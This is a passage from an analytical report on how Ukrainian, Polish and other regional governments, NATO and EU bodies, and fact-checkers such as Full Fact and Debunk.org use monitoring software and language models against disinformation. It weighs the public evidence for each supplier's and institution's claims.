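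Dmytro Pleshakov and Dmytro Bilash founded Osavul in 2022, after running a digital agency and a marketing startup. In an interview published by Osavul (2023), Pleshakov, the company's chief executive, named the CCD and the Ministry of Defence as clients but withheld the names of other state clients for security reasons. He said a separate department at the ministry deals with "situational awareness and information space analysis".

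The software collects posts from websites, social media and Telegram, including channels partly closed to outsiders. Its text analysis extracts narratives, emotions and viewpoints, and lets analysts search by meaning as well as by keyword. Its behavioural analysis looks at when accounts post, how similar their posts are and how the accounts are connected. Analysts use the results to judge how serious a threat is, and other people decide whether to publish a rebuttal or send the evidence to a platform. Pleshakov, who sells the software as a tool for detecting coordination, said in the interview that AI cannot accurately determine whether a campaign was coordinated.

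Osavul had state users before it had fully added language models. The Recursive, a news site on the region's startups, reported that Osavul planned to spend part of the $1 million it raised in 2023 on incorporating them. Osavul's *AI Module* now advertises a product that finds the narratives in a set of messages, measures each one's impact and generates reports. These functions closely resemble the language-model functions described in the previous section. The claim to measure impact is the most ambitious, since views and shares show that a post circulated but are much weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

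The company has described one case from November 2022, when Russian media claimed that NATO had given Ukraine donor blood infected with HIV and hepatitis. Pleshakov said that Osavul helped detect the story when it had only four or five mentions online. The CCD analysed how it was spreading and recommended a response, and the Health Ministry then published a detailed rebuttal. According to Osavul, the campaign failed to gain momentum.

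The case shows how an alert can pass from a supplier to an analyst and then to a ministry within hours. It is weaker evidence that the alert stopped the story, because many false stories get little attention even if nobody answers them, and Osavul chose this example from what it calls hundreds of attacks. Measuring the benefit would require knowing how many early alerts produced no result and how many stories the software missed.

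Osavul provides its services to the Ukrainian government for free, which may help to explain why the evidence comes mostly from interviews and product pages. A tender would normally set out what the software has to do, and a contract might require a minimum accuracy, but a service can be donated without either. Other customers and investors have to cover the costs. Euronews (2024) reported that the investors in a $3 million round were the German firm 42CAP, the Ukrainian fund SMRK and u.ventures, a fund backed by the US government.

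Some of the other public customers are easier to confirm. One client, NATO StratCom COE in Riga, credited Osavul with preparing its brief on Russia's use of generative AI, *Hijacking Reality* (2024). The Next Web's *Ukraine's startups are primed to play a key role* (2024) reports that the British and Ukrainian governments had also sought the company's insights. The largest number comes from the company itself. Bilash's slide presentation, *How governments can use AI to improve resilience*, puts the number of government agencies using the platform at 15 worldwide. It does not name them, so an outsider cannot check the figure or tell how much each agency uses the software.

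### Mantis Analytics, LetsData and OpenMinds

Mantis Analytics also grew out of volunteer work for the Council. One of its founders, Anton Tarasyuk, told AIN (2023), a Ukrainian technology news site, that its task was to identify the main narratives the enemy was promoting so that the state could counter them. By March 2025, however, the company was mainly selling risk analysis to businesses, such as on the safety of executives and travel routes, according to Resilience Media's *Ukrainian Startups vs Hybrid Threats* (2025). Allied defence ministries were still among its customers, but it is unclear whether the Council was.

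LetsData, founded by Andriy Kusy and Ksenia Iliuk in June 2022, looks for early signs of information attacks. It raised about $1.6 million in January 2025 and sells to government agencies and businesses, according to dev.ua's *One account reposted Russia Today content 86 times per second*. The company told Resilience Media that it monitors more than 50 countries and that its users include governments, militaries and strategic communications offices. It did not name them, so its state clients are harder to identify than Osavul's.

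LetsData also alerts clients when it recommends leaving a false story alone because it has few readers, and then watches whether the story grows. Iliuk described these alerts in DFRLab's *How Ukraine fights Russian disinformation*, a study based on 22 interviews from 2023. Such an alert is a forecast, so a ministry that relies on it needs to know how often stories that looked harmless later spread.

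How cautious a government should be about refuting marginal stories also depends on the stakes. In the weeks before the invasion, Ukraine's Foreign Ministry decided to refute every false story about Ukrainian attacks on Russia, however absurd, because any of them could serve as a pretext for war. Gosha Tykhyi, an adviser to the foreign minister, told the DFRLab researchers that the minister had to post another denial every two or three hours. Giving a marginal story more readers seemed a smaller risk than leaving it unanswered. A system trained on data from ordinary weeks to ignore marginal stories would have wrongly recommended leaving these unanswered.

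OpenMinds, the company that identified the Telegram bots in the Moldovan data of Tseng and colleagues, also works on reaching people in conflict zones and other places where Facebook and Google are unavailable. Its founder, Sviatoslav Hnizdovskyi, told Resilience Media that monitoring was only "the first step". The company has cooperated with Western national security institutions, but because it does more than monitoring, a contract with it does not by itself show that a government has bought a monitoring system.

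In ukrainian-studies.ca's *AI for freedom*, Halyna Padalko, a researcher on strategic communication, names these four suppliers and states that some of them work directly with the government, its communication units and the Council. She does not match each company to a client, so the suppliers' own accounts are the main evidence for the individual relationships.

### The armed forces, and tools without a state user

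Osavul's statement about the Ministry of Defence is the most specific evidence of AI monitoring on the military side. The Ministry of Defense of Ukraine's *Department of Strategic Communications* lists the department's official tasks, which include coordinating communications across the ministry and the armed forces, but does not establish what software anyone uses. In the DFRLab interviews, Taras Dzyuba, a representative of the armed forces, argued that coordinated monitoring allows them to detect disinformation quickly and reliably. DFRLab also found that each relevant government and military institution monitors in its own way, so the army may not use the same tools as the ministry.

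Some projects cover military subjects but are not military systems. The USCC, a Ukrainian security think tank, collected 9.6 million news items, posts, comments and videos by 2.5 million authors between November 2025 and May 2026. According to its *Strategic objectives of information influence*, it searched in Ukrainian and Russian for keywords on topics such as recruitment and soldiers absent without leave. It then used AI tools and a "net sentiment rate", which measures the balance between positive and negative mentions and so records tone, not stance.

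Private developers can now build similar tools. The Ukrainian IT specialist Dmytro Simonov made Syto, which reads well-known pro-Russian Telegram channels and lists their main narratives. For each narrative, it describes the goal, the manipulative techniques, the real problem being exploited and a way to prepare readers for it. In dev.ua's *Ukrainian IT expert created AI service for analyzing Russian “dumps”*, Simonov admitted that Syto made mistakes and suggested that it could interest journalists and intelligence officers, which does not show that any government uses it. Syto takes its channels from a list that the Security Service has labelled pro-Russian, and it cannot independently test whether they belong there.

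Other Ukrainian uses of AI have little to do with detection. The Foreign Ministry has a synthetic spokesperson, Victoria Shi, who reads scripted statements in several languages, and Ukrinform's *Ukraine unveils AI-powered fact-check bot to counter Russian disinformation* describes a bot for checking claims. The Ministry of Digital Transformation is working with the telecoms operator Kyivstar on a national language model for Ukrainian. According to ukrainian-studies.ca, its planned uses include chatbots, legal analysis and teaching. Running a model on Ukrainian hardware could suit an agency with secret data, but no such use has been announced yet.

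### Poland: official monitoring, but by what method?

In Poland, unlike in Ukraine, the public evidence comes from the state institute doing the work. NASK's *Monitoring content with disinformation potential* (2026) describes DEEPMNTRG5, a project to monitor and analyse content on social media and websites. The project also includes research and education to make the public administration and society more resilient to disinformation. The description confirms official monitoring but does not identify a language model or explain how the analysis works.

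The phrase "disinformation potential" is broad because it covers content that nobody has yet shown to be false or deceptive. Analysts can therefore look at a story early, when a response is most likely to help, but they will probably also read many lawful posts by people who are sincere or simply wrong. The number depends on decisions that the description does not cover, above all which accounts and keywords NASK follows and who reviews a post before it leaves the institute.

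The description could apply equally to a keyword search, embeddings or a language model. If NASK uses a language model, an obvious candidate would be PLLuM, a family of Polish models that NASK helped develop and the Ministry of Digital Affairs released in 2025. With a model running on its own computers, NASK would not have to send citizens' posts to a foreign company, and training on Polish text should help the model with idioms and political slang. But NASK's work on both PLLuM and DEEPMNTRG5 is not evidence that one uses the other, and whether PLLuM has any role in DEEPMNTRG5 remains an open question.

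In July 2026 NASK also announced a cooperation agreement with other Polish partners and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, with the stated aim of strengthening information security in Europe. The announcement does not show that the partners share a monitoring system. Such cooperation can involve training as well as software. According to the OECD, the same British office has supported the Ukrainian CSC's training school for officials.

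Much of the detailed public evidence on campaigns against Poland comes from outside the government. Nazari and colleagues traced Doppelganger's posts before the 2025 election. They published their counts and explained how they recognised the accounts, so readers can challenge their conclusions. To assess NASK's monitoring in the same way, readers would need its criteria and a sample of its decisions.

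### Moldova, Latvia and the rest of the region

Several monitoring efforts cover Moldova, but they are harder to connect to its government. Osavul's own case study, *Monitoring the Moldovan Democratic Process*, describes how the company used two of its tools to detect and attribute campaigns that tried to discredit reforms and reduce trust in institutions. This is evidence that Osavul did the work, but not that a Moldovan state body commissioned it or acted on the results.

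Osavul attributes the campaigns it describes to domestic actors whose messages match Russian narratives. At least some of these campaigns therefore fall outside FIMI, which excludes domestic sources. A government that bought such a tool would need evidence beyond the matching narratives, such as payments from Moscow, before treating a Moldovan party's campaign as a foreign operation.

The other Moldovan evidence comes from the companies, researchers and undercover reporters already mentioned. A government can benefit from their work by reading what they publish, without operating a language model itself.

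Latvia has a clear case of language models in use at a university rather than in government. Rīga Stradiņš University took part in PROMPT, an international project that has now ended. Its tools use large language models to identify persuasive techniques and narratives in disinformation, and are intended for journalists, researchers and media literacy experts. A ministry could adopt them, but someone would have to pay for data access, maintenance and trained staff. NATO's centre in Riga is an international body, so its studies and contracts are not evidence of what the Latvian government uses.

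The studies described earlier tested models in Lithuanian, Czech, Slovak and Bulgarian. They make it more plausible that a ministry in one of these countries could build or buy a working system, but they do not establish that any ministry has done so.

The same caution applies to Gerulata Technologies, a Bratislava company that sells software for monitoring online information. It helped develop SlovakBERT, an early language model trained on Slovak text, so it has expertise that most foreign suppliers lack. That expertise is a reason for a government to consider the company, but proof that a state has deployed its software would require a contract, an official's confirmation or a government report that used it.

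Strategy papers are equally weak evidence that a government uses language models. The OECD lists Estonia and Slovakia among the countries that include guidance on hostile information threats in broader national strategies. This shows that both governments recognise the problem, but not whether their analysts use language models, keyword searches or spreadsheets. It is equally unclear what analysts use in Romania, a frequent target of the campaigns described earlier.

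### Who should do the monitoring?

Governments can employ their own analysts, buy a service or rely on civil society, and Ukraine does all three. An in-house unit can work with classified information and warn decision-makers directly. The law can also define its task, and France, though outside the region, has gone furthest in this with VIGINUM. A decree allows the agency to collect public personal data automatically, the national data protection authority supervises its data handling, and a separate committee follows its work. Outsiders therefore have someone to question even when they cannot see every alert.

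In-house units are hard to staff and fund. The OECD found that Ukraine's centres lacked data analysts and people with good English, and recommended that foreign partners concentrate on training in data analysis and AI. Basic courses were less useful because Ukrainian officials sometimes knew at least as much as the experts sent to teach them. Ukraine's broadcasting regulator, which also monitors YouTube and Telegram for war-related disinformation, received about 40% less in 2025 than its legal funding formula requires.

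A supplier can provide engineers and software much sooner. Stanislav Lurie, who runs Osavul's office in Ukraine, told Resilience Media that most state organisations were watching only traditional media when the company began collecting data from Telegram and TikTok. But companies have to go where there are customers, as Mantis did when it turned to corporate security. The supplier also decides how to build and update the model. Unless the state keeps its own set of labelled posts to test each version, it may not notice when an updated model starts to miss a campaign or flag more genuine users.

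Civil society groups can monitor from outside government, publish more of what they find and check the government's own claims. The Ukrainian newsroom Texty uses AI to follow about 1,000 Russian sites and Telegram channels, and the watchdogs VoxUkraine and Detector Media have built software that tracks false claims across languages. But these groups depend on donors and have no power to act on a warning. Kovalenko argued at a Kyiv conference in 2025 that Europe had made NGOs fully responsible for responding to disinformation, and that this kept democracies on the defensive. He wanted military organisations to conduct information operations against enemy states, a much larger step than giving a ministry better monitoring.

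Ukrainians disagree about whether so many monitors are a strength. Those DFRLab interviewed in 2023 were not worried about overlap, because they would rather several teams saw the same false story than none. The OECD accepts that overlap can make the system more resilient, but found that gaps in coordination often led to late or contradictory responses. Officials compensate with chat groups and personal contacts, which work quickly but break down when someone changes jobs. Some of the OECD's interviewees suggested a single centre with a clear mandate.

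Both views can be right, because detecting a story and responding to it are different tasks. When a second team finds the same story, the duplication takes some staff time but may catch an error. Different denials from two ministries, however, can confuse the public. This favours having many teams monitor for stories but agreeing on a single procedure for responding to them.

Overlap protects against errors only if the teams use different sources and methods. The CCD and the Ministry of Defence both appeared on Osavul's client list in 2023. If two analysts receive the same alert from the same software, their agreement adds little, because a channel missing from the supplier's data or a mistake in its model would affect both.

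## What do NATO and EU bodies build and share?

NATO is buying a monitoring service for the whole alliance, and Osavul is one of the suppliers. The EU's diplomatic service also monitors campaigns, but its most useful contribution is a common way of recording incidents so that others can use the records. Most other bodies in this field write studies, train people or develop doctrine. Outsiders often confuse them, partly because the centres in Riga and Helsinki have similar names and neither belongs to NATO's command structure.

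| Body | What it is | Main products | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO StratCom COE, Riga | Centre accredited by NATO, outside its command | Virtual Manipulation Briefs | Published series |
| | | InfoRange | Launched, for training |
| | | AI Laboratory | Launched, no named tool |
| Allied Command Transformation, Norfolk (US) | NATO command | Cognitive Warfare Concept | A concept, not software |
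| NATO Communications and Information Agency | NATO's technology buyer | Monitoring service | Supplier chosen, deployment begun |
| | | Data platform with access to AI | Announced |
| Hybrid CoE, Helsinki | Autonomous centre of 35 states | Studies, training, attribution method | In use |
| EEAS, Brussels | The EU's diplomatic service | Shared incident records | In use |
| European Commission, with the EEAS | The EU's executive | European Democracy Shield | Policy package of November 2025 |

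### Who speaks for whom?

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom COE) in Riga does not speak for NATO, so if its researchers attribute a campaign to Russia, that is not an accusation by NATO. NATO (2026) defines a centre of excellence as a body that one or more countries set up and sponsor to offer the alliance expertise in one subject. NATO accredits such centres, but they remain outside its command structure. NATO StratCom COE also states on its website that it is not subordinate to any other NATO entity.

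Allied Command Transformation (ACT) is one of NATO's two strategic commands and prepares the alliance for future wars. Hybrid CoE serves both NATO and the EU but is independent of them. According to Hanhijärvi's paper, its role is to provide expertise, training and networks.

Governments warn one another about information threats through separate NATO, EU and G7 channels. NATO (2024) describes a Rapid Response Group in which experts from the alliance and its members flag and respond to such threats. The group complements the EU's Rapid Alert System and a similar G7 mechanism. A country in both NATO and the EU, such as Poland, can send the same warning through both.

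NATO's joint centre with Ukraine in Bydgoszcz, Poland, hosted a three-day exercise that combined cyberattacks on critical infrastructure with AI-generated disinformation. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, identifies coordination, awareness and speed as the alliance's weak points. Better software could help with awareness and speed, but coordination would still require 32 governments to agree on what to say.

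### The service NATO is buying

NATO calls its monitoring "information environment assessment" and builds its official approach to information threats on it. The Secretary General made the programme a high priority at the 2022 Madrid summit, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Information Environment Assessment Capability Programme Plan Initiated* (2023). The choice of supplier became public only in February 2026. The programme began before ChatGPT existed, so NATO has had to write its requirements while the technology was changing.

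*Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC) Data Service* (2024), a notice from the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), describes a data service that NATO wanted to buy for an estimated €11.67 million up to the end of 2028. The supplier obtains data through contracts with social media companies, news services and other vendors, and scrapes other sources as a fallback. Its software must group texts by meaning, measure sentiment, map networks and detect manipulation. NATO's analysts use dashboards, warnings and a workspace for their own data analysis. The published summary sets no minimum accuracy, although the full bidding documents may do so.

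Brandwatch (2026), a British company that helps businesses track what people say about their brands, announced on 10 February that NATO had selected its consortium with Blackbird.AI. Osavul is a specialist partner. In the announcement, a NATO official praised the system for improving the alliance's analysis, but the praise is weak evidence of performance because the announcement was about the contract award. Osavul has since announced that it has begun deployment.

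Osavul has also supplied Ukrainian state bodies, so an alarm raised in both Kyiv and Brussels may come from the same software. The consortium's other data and tools reduce this risk, but analysts would still need to record which supplier produced each finding.

NATO's plans for language models are clearer in a separate purchase. NCIA's *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC) Data Platform* (2026) describes a €5 million system on which analysts would combine commercial data, label it and write reports. The platform must connect to NATO-accredited AI services through two interfaces commonly used with language models. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets a model use outside programs and data. The other follows OpenAI's format, but many other companies' models also support that format, so the requirement does not show which model NATO will use.

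The platform will offer these AI services only on NATO's unclassified network. On the classified network, analysts will get tools to collaborate and to request and distribute information. This protects secrets, but the AI services cannot combine public posts with intercepted messages or reports from human sources, which may be the only evidence of who ordered a campaign. NCIA planned to award the contract on 30 November 2026 and finish the installation within a year, so analysts may not have the full platform until late 2027.

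NCIA's *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC) Audience Research* (2026) announces separate surveys and interviews covering every member country, because monitoring posts does not show NATO what people think. *The fight against information threats at NATO*, an interview published by the French Ministry of Armed Forces, gives an example of how such research is used. Polls showed that part of the Bulgarian population had come to view NATO less favourably. NATO responded with a television documentary about the country's accession, choosing television to reach older people, whom a language model reading only social media could easily have missed.

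### Riga's simulated public

The Riga centre's Virtual Manipulation Briefs, which analyse hostile messaging and its methods, are its closest product to ordinary monitoring. They include the brief on generative AI that Osavul helped prepare. The centre publishes the findings, but readers cannot run the analysis on their own posts. The centre also tests models' accuracy, and *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) examines AI-run accounts.

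InfoRange is a training simulator that NATO StratCom COE built with private companies. It models the networks through which information spreads and the audiences that receive it. Generative AI helps design exercises and produces the reactions of outside actors and the public. A press officer can practise answering a false story and see how the simulated public responds, without spreading the story to real people.

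It is hard to know whether real people would respond as simulated audiences do. NATO StratCom COE planned the SYNESIS exercise for October 2026 to show how trainees' efforts correlate with effects on simulated audiences. Such a correlation would show that the simulator responds to what trainees do. The centre would have to compare the simulation with surveys or experiments in Moldova to learn whether the same message would work there. Otherwise, trainees might learn to persuade a language model instead of the public.

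The centre's AI Laboratory is at an earlier stage. The centre's director, Jānis Sārts, said the laboratory would be presented at a conference in Riga in October 2025, according to BB.LV's *Artificial Intelligence Will Determine the Winner in Future Hybrid and Cognitive Wars* (2025). That month, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Shaping the Future of Strategic Communications in NATO* (2025) still described it as under development, and HSToday's *NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence Launches New AI Laboratory* later reported its launch. NATO StratCom COE lists simulations, election security, prediction and AI agents among the laboratory's subjects. It promises validated prototypes but does not name any, so the laboratory is still a research programme.

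### "Cognitive warfare"

NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) uses the term "cognitive warfare" for attempts to influence how people, including soldiers and political leaders, think and make decisions. More than 20 member countries have contributed to its Cognitive Warfare Concept, which ACT says is meant to give them a shared account of how such attacks work.

In an article summarised in a June 2026 newsletter from NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT), Tanna Krewson explains why ACT wants a broader term than disinformation. She argues that people judge information largely by whether it fits their identity. An attacker can therefore use true statements to convince one group that another threatens it, and a fact-check will not stop this. Krewson wants NATO to prepare for such attacks in its exercises and to strengthen trust within societies. She also warns that another AI tool cannot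 be the whole solution.

This is a sensible objection to relying on claim matching, but acting on it makes detection harder. Ordinary politicians also appeal to identity and fear, so a model trained to find such appeals would flag much lawful campaigning. ComplexDiscovery reports that the German researchers Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal criticised ACT's concept for "conceptual stretching". This vagueness makes a detector harder to build, because annotators cannot label a category consistently if they disagree about its limits.

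### The EU's common record

The EEAS has put more effort into making different teams' findings compatible, mainly by recording incidents in STIX. Smith and colleagues explain how teams can load these records into OpenCTI, an open-source program that stores them and shows the links between them. An analyst in Warsaw who enters a suspicious website could find that a team in Bucharest had already linked it to another campaign. The open project DAD-CDM is extending STIX with objects for describing disinformation.

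Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one team wrongly labels a website as Russian and five others import the label, the database may seem to contain six findings when there is only one. Smith and colleagues therefore advise analysts to assess how trustworthy an attribution from another source is. Platforms make this difficult when they announce the removal of a state's network but don't release the technical data behind the attribution.

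The European Democracy Shield is a package of policies, not a detection tool. The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented it on 12 November 2025. Res Publica describes it as an instrument against foreign information manipulation. Its plans include a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where governments and EU institutions can share warnings and expertise. The Shield could strengthen the demand for monitoring tools and the networks that use them.

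EU research money has produced some usable tools. The best known is InVID-WeVerify, a free browser plug-in that journalists use to check images and videos. It was first released in 2017, before the current language models. PROMPT's tools for finding narratives are newer. Research Latvia's *Getting Ahead of Disinformation* describes another project, which runs until December 2027. The University of Latvia leads its 13 partners, which include Internews Ukraine. Such projects often struggle once their grants end, because data and updates still need funding.

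### From a suspicious post to a named state

The centres in Riga and Helsinki proposed the Information Influence Attribution Framework in 2022, and ADAC.io, an EU-funded project at Lund University, developed it further. Analysts who use it collect three kinds of evidence, consider the legal and ethical consequences, state their confidence and specify how far a government is responsible. The evidence can come from open sources, from private owners such as platforms, or from secret intelligence.

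Smith and colleagues applied it to the campaign about corruption in Ukraine described earlier, which used synchronised Telegram posts and copied comments. Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications and Osavul had collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption, in Ukrainian and Russian, between July and December 2023. They identified 86 "information incidents", each with at least six messages on a shared theme.

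**Technical evidence** consists of traces such as domain registrations, server addresses, posting times and payments. Here, Osavul's platform identified 462 Russia-affiliated sources and 223 bots. Together with the synchronised posting, these findings gave moderate to high confidence. A language model can write database queries and summarise the results, but it cannot supply registration details the owner has hidden or bank records the analysts never obtained.

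**Behavioural evidence** concerns how a campaign works, and here it includes the copied comments. A language model could suggest which of DISARM's roughly 391 behaviours the comments match, but it could not determine whether a commenter was a paid worker or a volunteer who agreed with the text. Smith and colleagues had high confidence in this evidence.

**Contextual evidence** covers the content, its timing, its intended audience and who benefits. The analysts found seven narratives, including that Ukraine's leaders profit while soldiers suffer and that Ukraine resells Western weapons. Messages increased after President Volodymyr Zelensky visited the United States in December 2023. A language model is most useful at this stage because it can find narratives and compare them with Russian official statements. Smith and colleagues again had high confidence, but part of their reasoning is circular.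 They had classified incidents as pro-Kremlin based on the incidents' narratives and channels, so the narratives' resemblance to Kremlin messaging partly results from that selection.

Analysts have to assess legal and ethical questions throughout the investigation. A language model can list these questions but cannot settle them. Analysts have to ask whether they may join a private group under a false name, whether publication would expose a source and whether naming someone is proportionate. For example, they might decide not to name an EU resident who spreads pro-Kremlin opinions, but reconsider if they find direct links to a Russian company.

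Analysts then state their confidence. In the corruption case it was "high", meaning at least 80%. These labels need a defined scale, because ADAC.io's own scale calls that range "very high" and uses "high" for 60 to 79%. A model can also write "80%", but the number means little unless someone has checked how often the model's past judgements at that level were right.

The last step is to place the state's role on a ten-stage scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. A state encourages an operation if outside actors control it and the government supports it as a matter of policy. It shapes the operation if it also gives some help, such as informal coordination with officials. If the government coordinates the outside actors and assists them, often secretly, the operation is state-coordinated. At higher stages, the government gives orders or uses its own staff.

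Smith and colleagues placed the corruption campaign between state-shaped and state-coordinated. The evidence that the campaign was pro-Russian and coordinated is stronger than the evidence for this degree of state control. They say that proving state coordination often requires private information, such as contracts or evidence of technical support, and they had no contracts, payment records or internal documents. They argue that the amplification by state media, the changing messages and the resources used make up for this gap. Those signs are relevant, but a well-funded group that follows the Kremlin's line without instructions could produce many of them.

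The framework is still better than a bare accusation because it shows readers where the evidence is weak. Smith and colleagues recommend that each major public claim state a confidence range, the kinds of evidence behind it and the main gaps. They expect organisations linked to Russia to challenge more attributions in court, where an analyst would have to explain the evidence for a claim that a language model had drafted.

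### The American withdrawal

The United States reduced its role in this work in stages. On 16 April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, the successor to the Global Engagement Center. In September 2025 it told European governments that it was ending 2024 agreements on a common approach to identifying and exposing disinformation from states such as Russia and China. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including Hybrid CoE, which it had helped to found in 2017. The US government has also put pressure on European organisations that do this work.

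Hybrid CoE continued without the United States, and in March 2026 listed 35 participating states. European members can replace American money and staff there more easily than American intelligence or diplomatic influence. In June 2024, for example, the United States, Britain and Canada jointly accused Russia of plotting to interfere in Moldova's presidential election. Such joint accusations are harder to prepare now that the State Department's office has closed and the agreements have ended, even if European analysts detect the same campaigns.

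The January order did not withdraw the United States from NATO, so the country remains part of ACT and the alliance's monitoring programme. The programme also relies on American companies, since Blackbird.AI and Brandwatch's parent company, Cision, are both American.

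## How do fact-checkers use language models?

Fact-checkers use language models mainly to find claims worth checking and to spot repeats of claims they have already refuted. Models also transcribe, translate and search, but a person normally decides whether a claim is true. Researchers in Central and Eastern Europe have built several such tools, but there is much less evidence of which ones newsrooms use every day. Most figures on the time saved come from the tools' makers.

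### From the morning list to the published check

Fact-checkers first have to choose what to check. Full Fact, a British charity that also licenses its software to other organisations, collects about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday from newspapers, broadcasts, online videos, social media posts and parliamentary records. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), one model sorts the articles into 17 topics. Others pick out the claims, identify who made them and score their "checkworthiness", which is how likely each claim is to be worth checking, not how likely it is to be false. Staff see the top claims each morning.

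Generative models help most with long recordings. Full Fact uses them to search transcripts of health videos for specific claims, advice and emotive language. Its tool found the section of a popular two-hour podcast that contained vaccine misinformation, so the checkers could go straight to it. During televised debates, a live transcript can alert them to a repeated claim while the politician is still on air.

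A model that selects claims needs examples in the language it will process. *Zbiory danych i modele językowe stosowane w języku polskim* (Stróżyna, 2025) presents a set of labelled Polish texts and a model that classifies statements by whether they need verification. Stróżyna works at the Poznań University of Economics and Business, whose OpenFact project develops fact-checking tools for Polish.

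The next step, claim matching, would save a checker in Chișinău from repeating a colleague's research in Bucharest on, say, the invented story about 10,000 Romanian soldiers leaving for Ukraine. Full Fact found that comparing embeddings alone often confused people or places, which could match a claim about Romanian soldiers to a fact-check about Polish ones. It added software that recognises names and parts of speech, then trained another model to predict whether two claims match. Full Fact calls the result "far more accurate" but gives no figures. When several British MPs repeated a misleading claim about migrant numbers, the tool found the repeats and Full Fact asked for corrections.

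Matching also requires a good archive. Melo detektorius, the fact-checking arm of the Lithuanian news site Delfi, has checked over 2,000 claims in Lithuanian and 1,000 in Russian, according to Daily FT's *Inside Lithuania's digital frontline*. The team finds claims through its own monitoring and readers' tips.

Models help less with new claims, which still need research. For the story about the soldiers, the checker would ask the defence ministry, look for the supposed order and trace the figure to its first appearance. *Fact-checking as a quasi-media institution* analyses 599 cases that Demagog, a Polish fact-checking organisation, handled in the election year of 2023. Health was the most frequent subject, and Demagog's most common method was original investigation with open-source tools. Claim matching cannot replace this work, because it only works once someone has investigated the claim.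 Demagog started in 2014 in cooperation with Czech and Slovak groups of the same name, according to its 2023 application to the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checkers. It is unclear whether Demagog uses the new Polish models.

Fact-checkers differ in how they draft articles. At Full Fact, people write and edit every article and, where appropriate, first offer the person who made the claim a chance to reply. Elsewhere, AI speeds up research, translation and "content production", according to Media Rights Agenda's *Poynter Institute Releases 2025 Fact-Checkers Report, Highlighting Crisis, Growth in Industry*. "Content production" could mean anything from writing a caption to writing a complete draft.

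### Answering the public

Some fact-checkers let the public choose which claims to check. Gwara Media, an outlet in Kharkiv, launched the bot Perevirka ("verification") at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion, and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation recommended it. Users send the bot a text, photo, video or link, and Gwara Media's *Perevirka do it together* promises a reasoned conclusion from a team of fact-checkers. Ukrinform called the bot "AI-powered" and said its team uses AI tools and replies within minutes. The bot is therefore mainly a quick way to reach human checkers.

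According to Gwara Media, which makes Perevirka, more than 50,000 people had used it and its checkers had processed almost 82,000 requests by the time it joined the International Fact-Checking Network. These figures measure demand, not accuracy or speed. Gwara emphasises that it does not choose which news to check. This is a good answer to accusations of political selection, but it also means an organised group could fill the queue with trivial requests.

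Fact-checkers have also pooled their work in the Global Fact-Check Chatbot. According to RoundCheck, sixty members of the International Fact-Checking Network helped create it, along with the network's European counterpart and regional alliances. The chatbot is meant to spread existing fact-checks in several languages. It is unclear what part language models play at StopFake, the Ukrainian site that has refuted Russian stories since 2014.

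### Why a person decides

Full Fact uses its models to identify who is claiming what and whether two claims mean the same thing, which can be determined from the text itself. It never uses them to judge whether a claim is true, which depends on facts outside the text. Outsiders easily miss this distinction. Pilati and Venturini (2025), for example, describe Full Fact's system as one that verifies the accuracy of claims.

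Full Fact also argued, in February 2025, that no model could reliably judge truth because that requires reasoning and knowledge of the world. This argument is weaker now because current models reason much better and can search the web for evidence. Their searches can still return planted pages, however, and there are other reasons to leave the verdict to a person. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) explains that the network's code requires fact-checkers to document their sources so that others can replicate the check. Someone also has to answer complaints, publish corrections and, increasingly, defend the article in court.

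A company can also change its model without telling its users. The network's director, Angie Holan, told AFP that AI assistants sometimes "fabricate results" or give biased answers after human coders change their instructions. A newsroom that let such an assistant decide its verdicts would have trouble explaining why the same claim was rated "false" one day and "misleading" the next.

A language model can influence fact-checking even when people decide the verdicts, because the checker usually sees only the claims the model has selected. If a model gave high scores to blunt statements with numbers and low scores to insinuations, a party that prefers insinuation would face fewer checks, even if every published verdict were correct. To detect this bias, an organisation would have to read a random sample of the claims that the model ranked low.

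### Debunk.org's filter

Debunk.org, a Lithuanian think tank and NGO, has relied on software and volunteers since it began as the platform Demaskuok.lt. At first, the software flagged articles containing certain keywords. Baltic volunteers known as "elves", who counter Russian trolls, read the flagged articles and rated the threat, and journalists then received the articles with the volunteers' comments. The director, Viktoras Daukšas, told DW that the "best result" from spotting a false story to refuting it was two hours, but this doesn't show how long it usually took.

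Slides by Debunk EU (2020), as the organisation was then called, show seven newsrooms at the end of this chain. The elves analysed the 2% of articles that seemed most harmful. EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* later reported that the software received 1 million items a month and let analysts focus on 10,000 to 15,000 of them.

This is a large reduction in reading, but the figures are Debunk.org's own and measure only workload. A filter that discarded 99% of items at random would reduce the reading just as much. One would have to read a sample of the discarded items to learn how much disinformation Debunk.org's filter misses. Google News Initiative's *Combatting online disinformation* reports that Debunk.org analysed 9,881 articles between April and June 2020 and found 617 cases of disinformation about Covid-19 and the Baltic states. This is about one case for every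 16 articles, so someone still had to read them carefully.

Debunk.org's analysts first examine the source, the content and the circumstances, according to its *Methodology*. They also place each influence operation on the six-category Breakout Scale, which helps them decide which operations deserve attention first. For Russian outlets, they use a scheme from the US State Department's Global Engagement Center. The State Department has closed that centre's successor, so others will have to keep the scheme up to date.

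By January 2026, Debunk.org and its partners were researching disinformation in 22 countries using both experts and AI, according to the EESC, an EU advisory body. The term "AI" covers both language models and older software. *Disinformation & Misinformation Analysis Center*, Debunk.org's home page, lists an audit of how well chatbots resist disinformation, so its staff do test language models. The page also lists a 2025 report on Debunk.org's work as a trusted flagger. Platforms must give priority to trusted flaggers' reports of illegal content, so Debunk.org's mistakes can have consequences beyond a wrong article.

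### Tools in search of users

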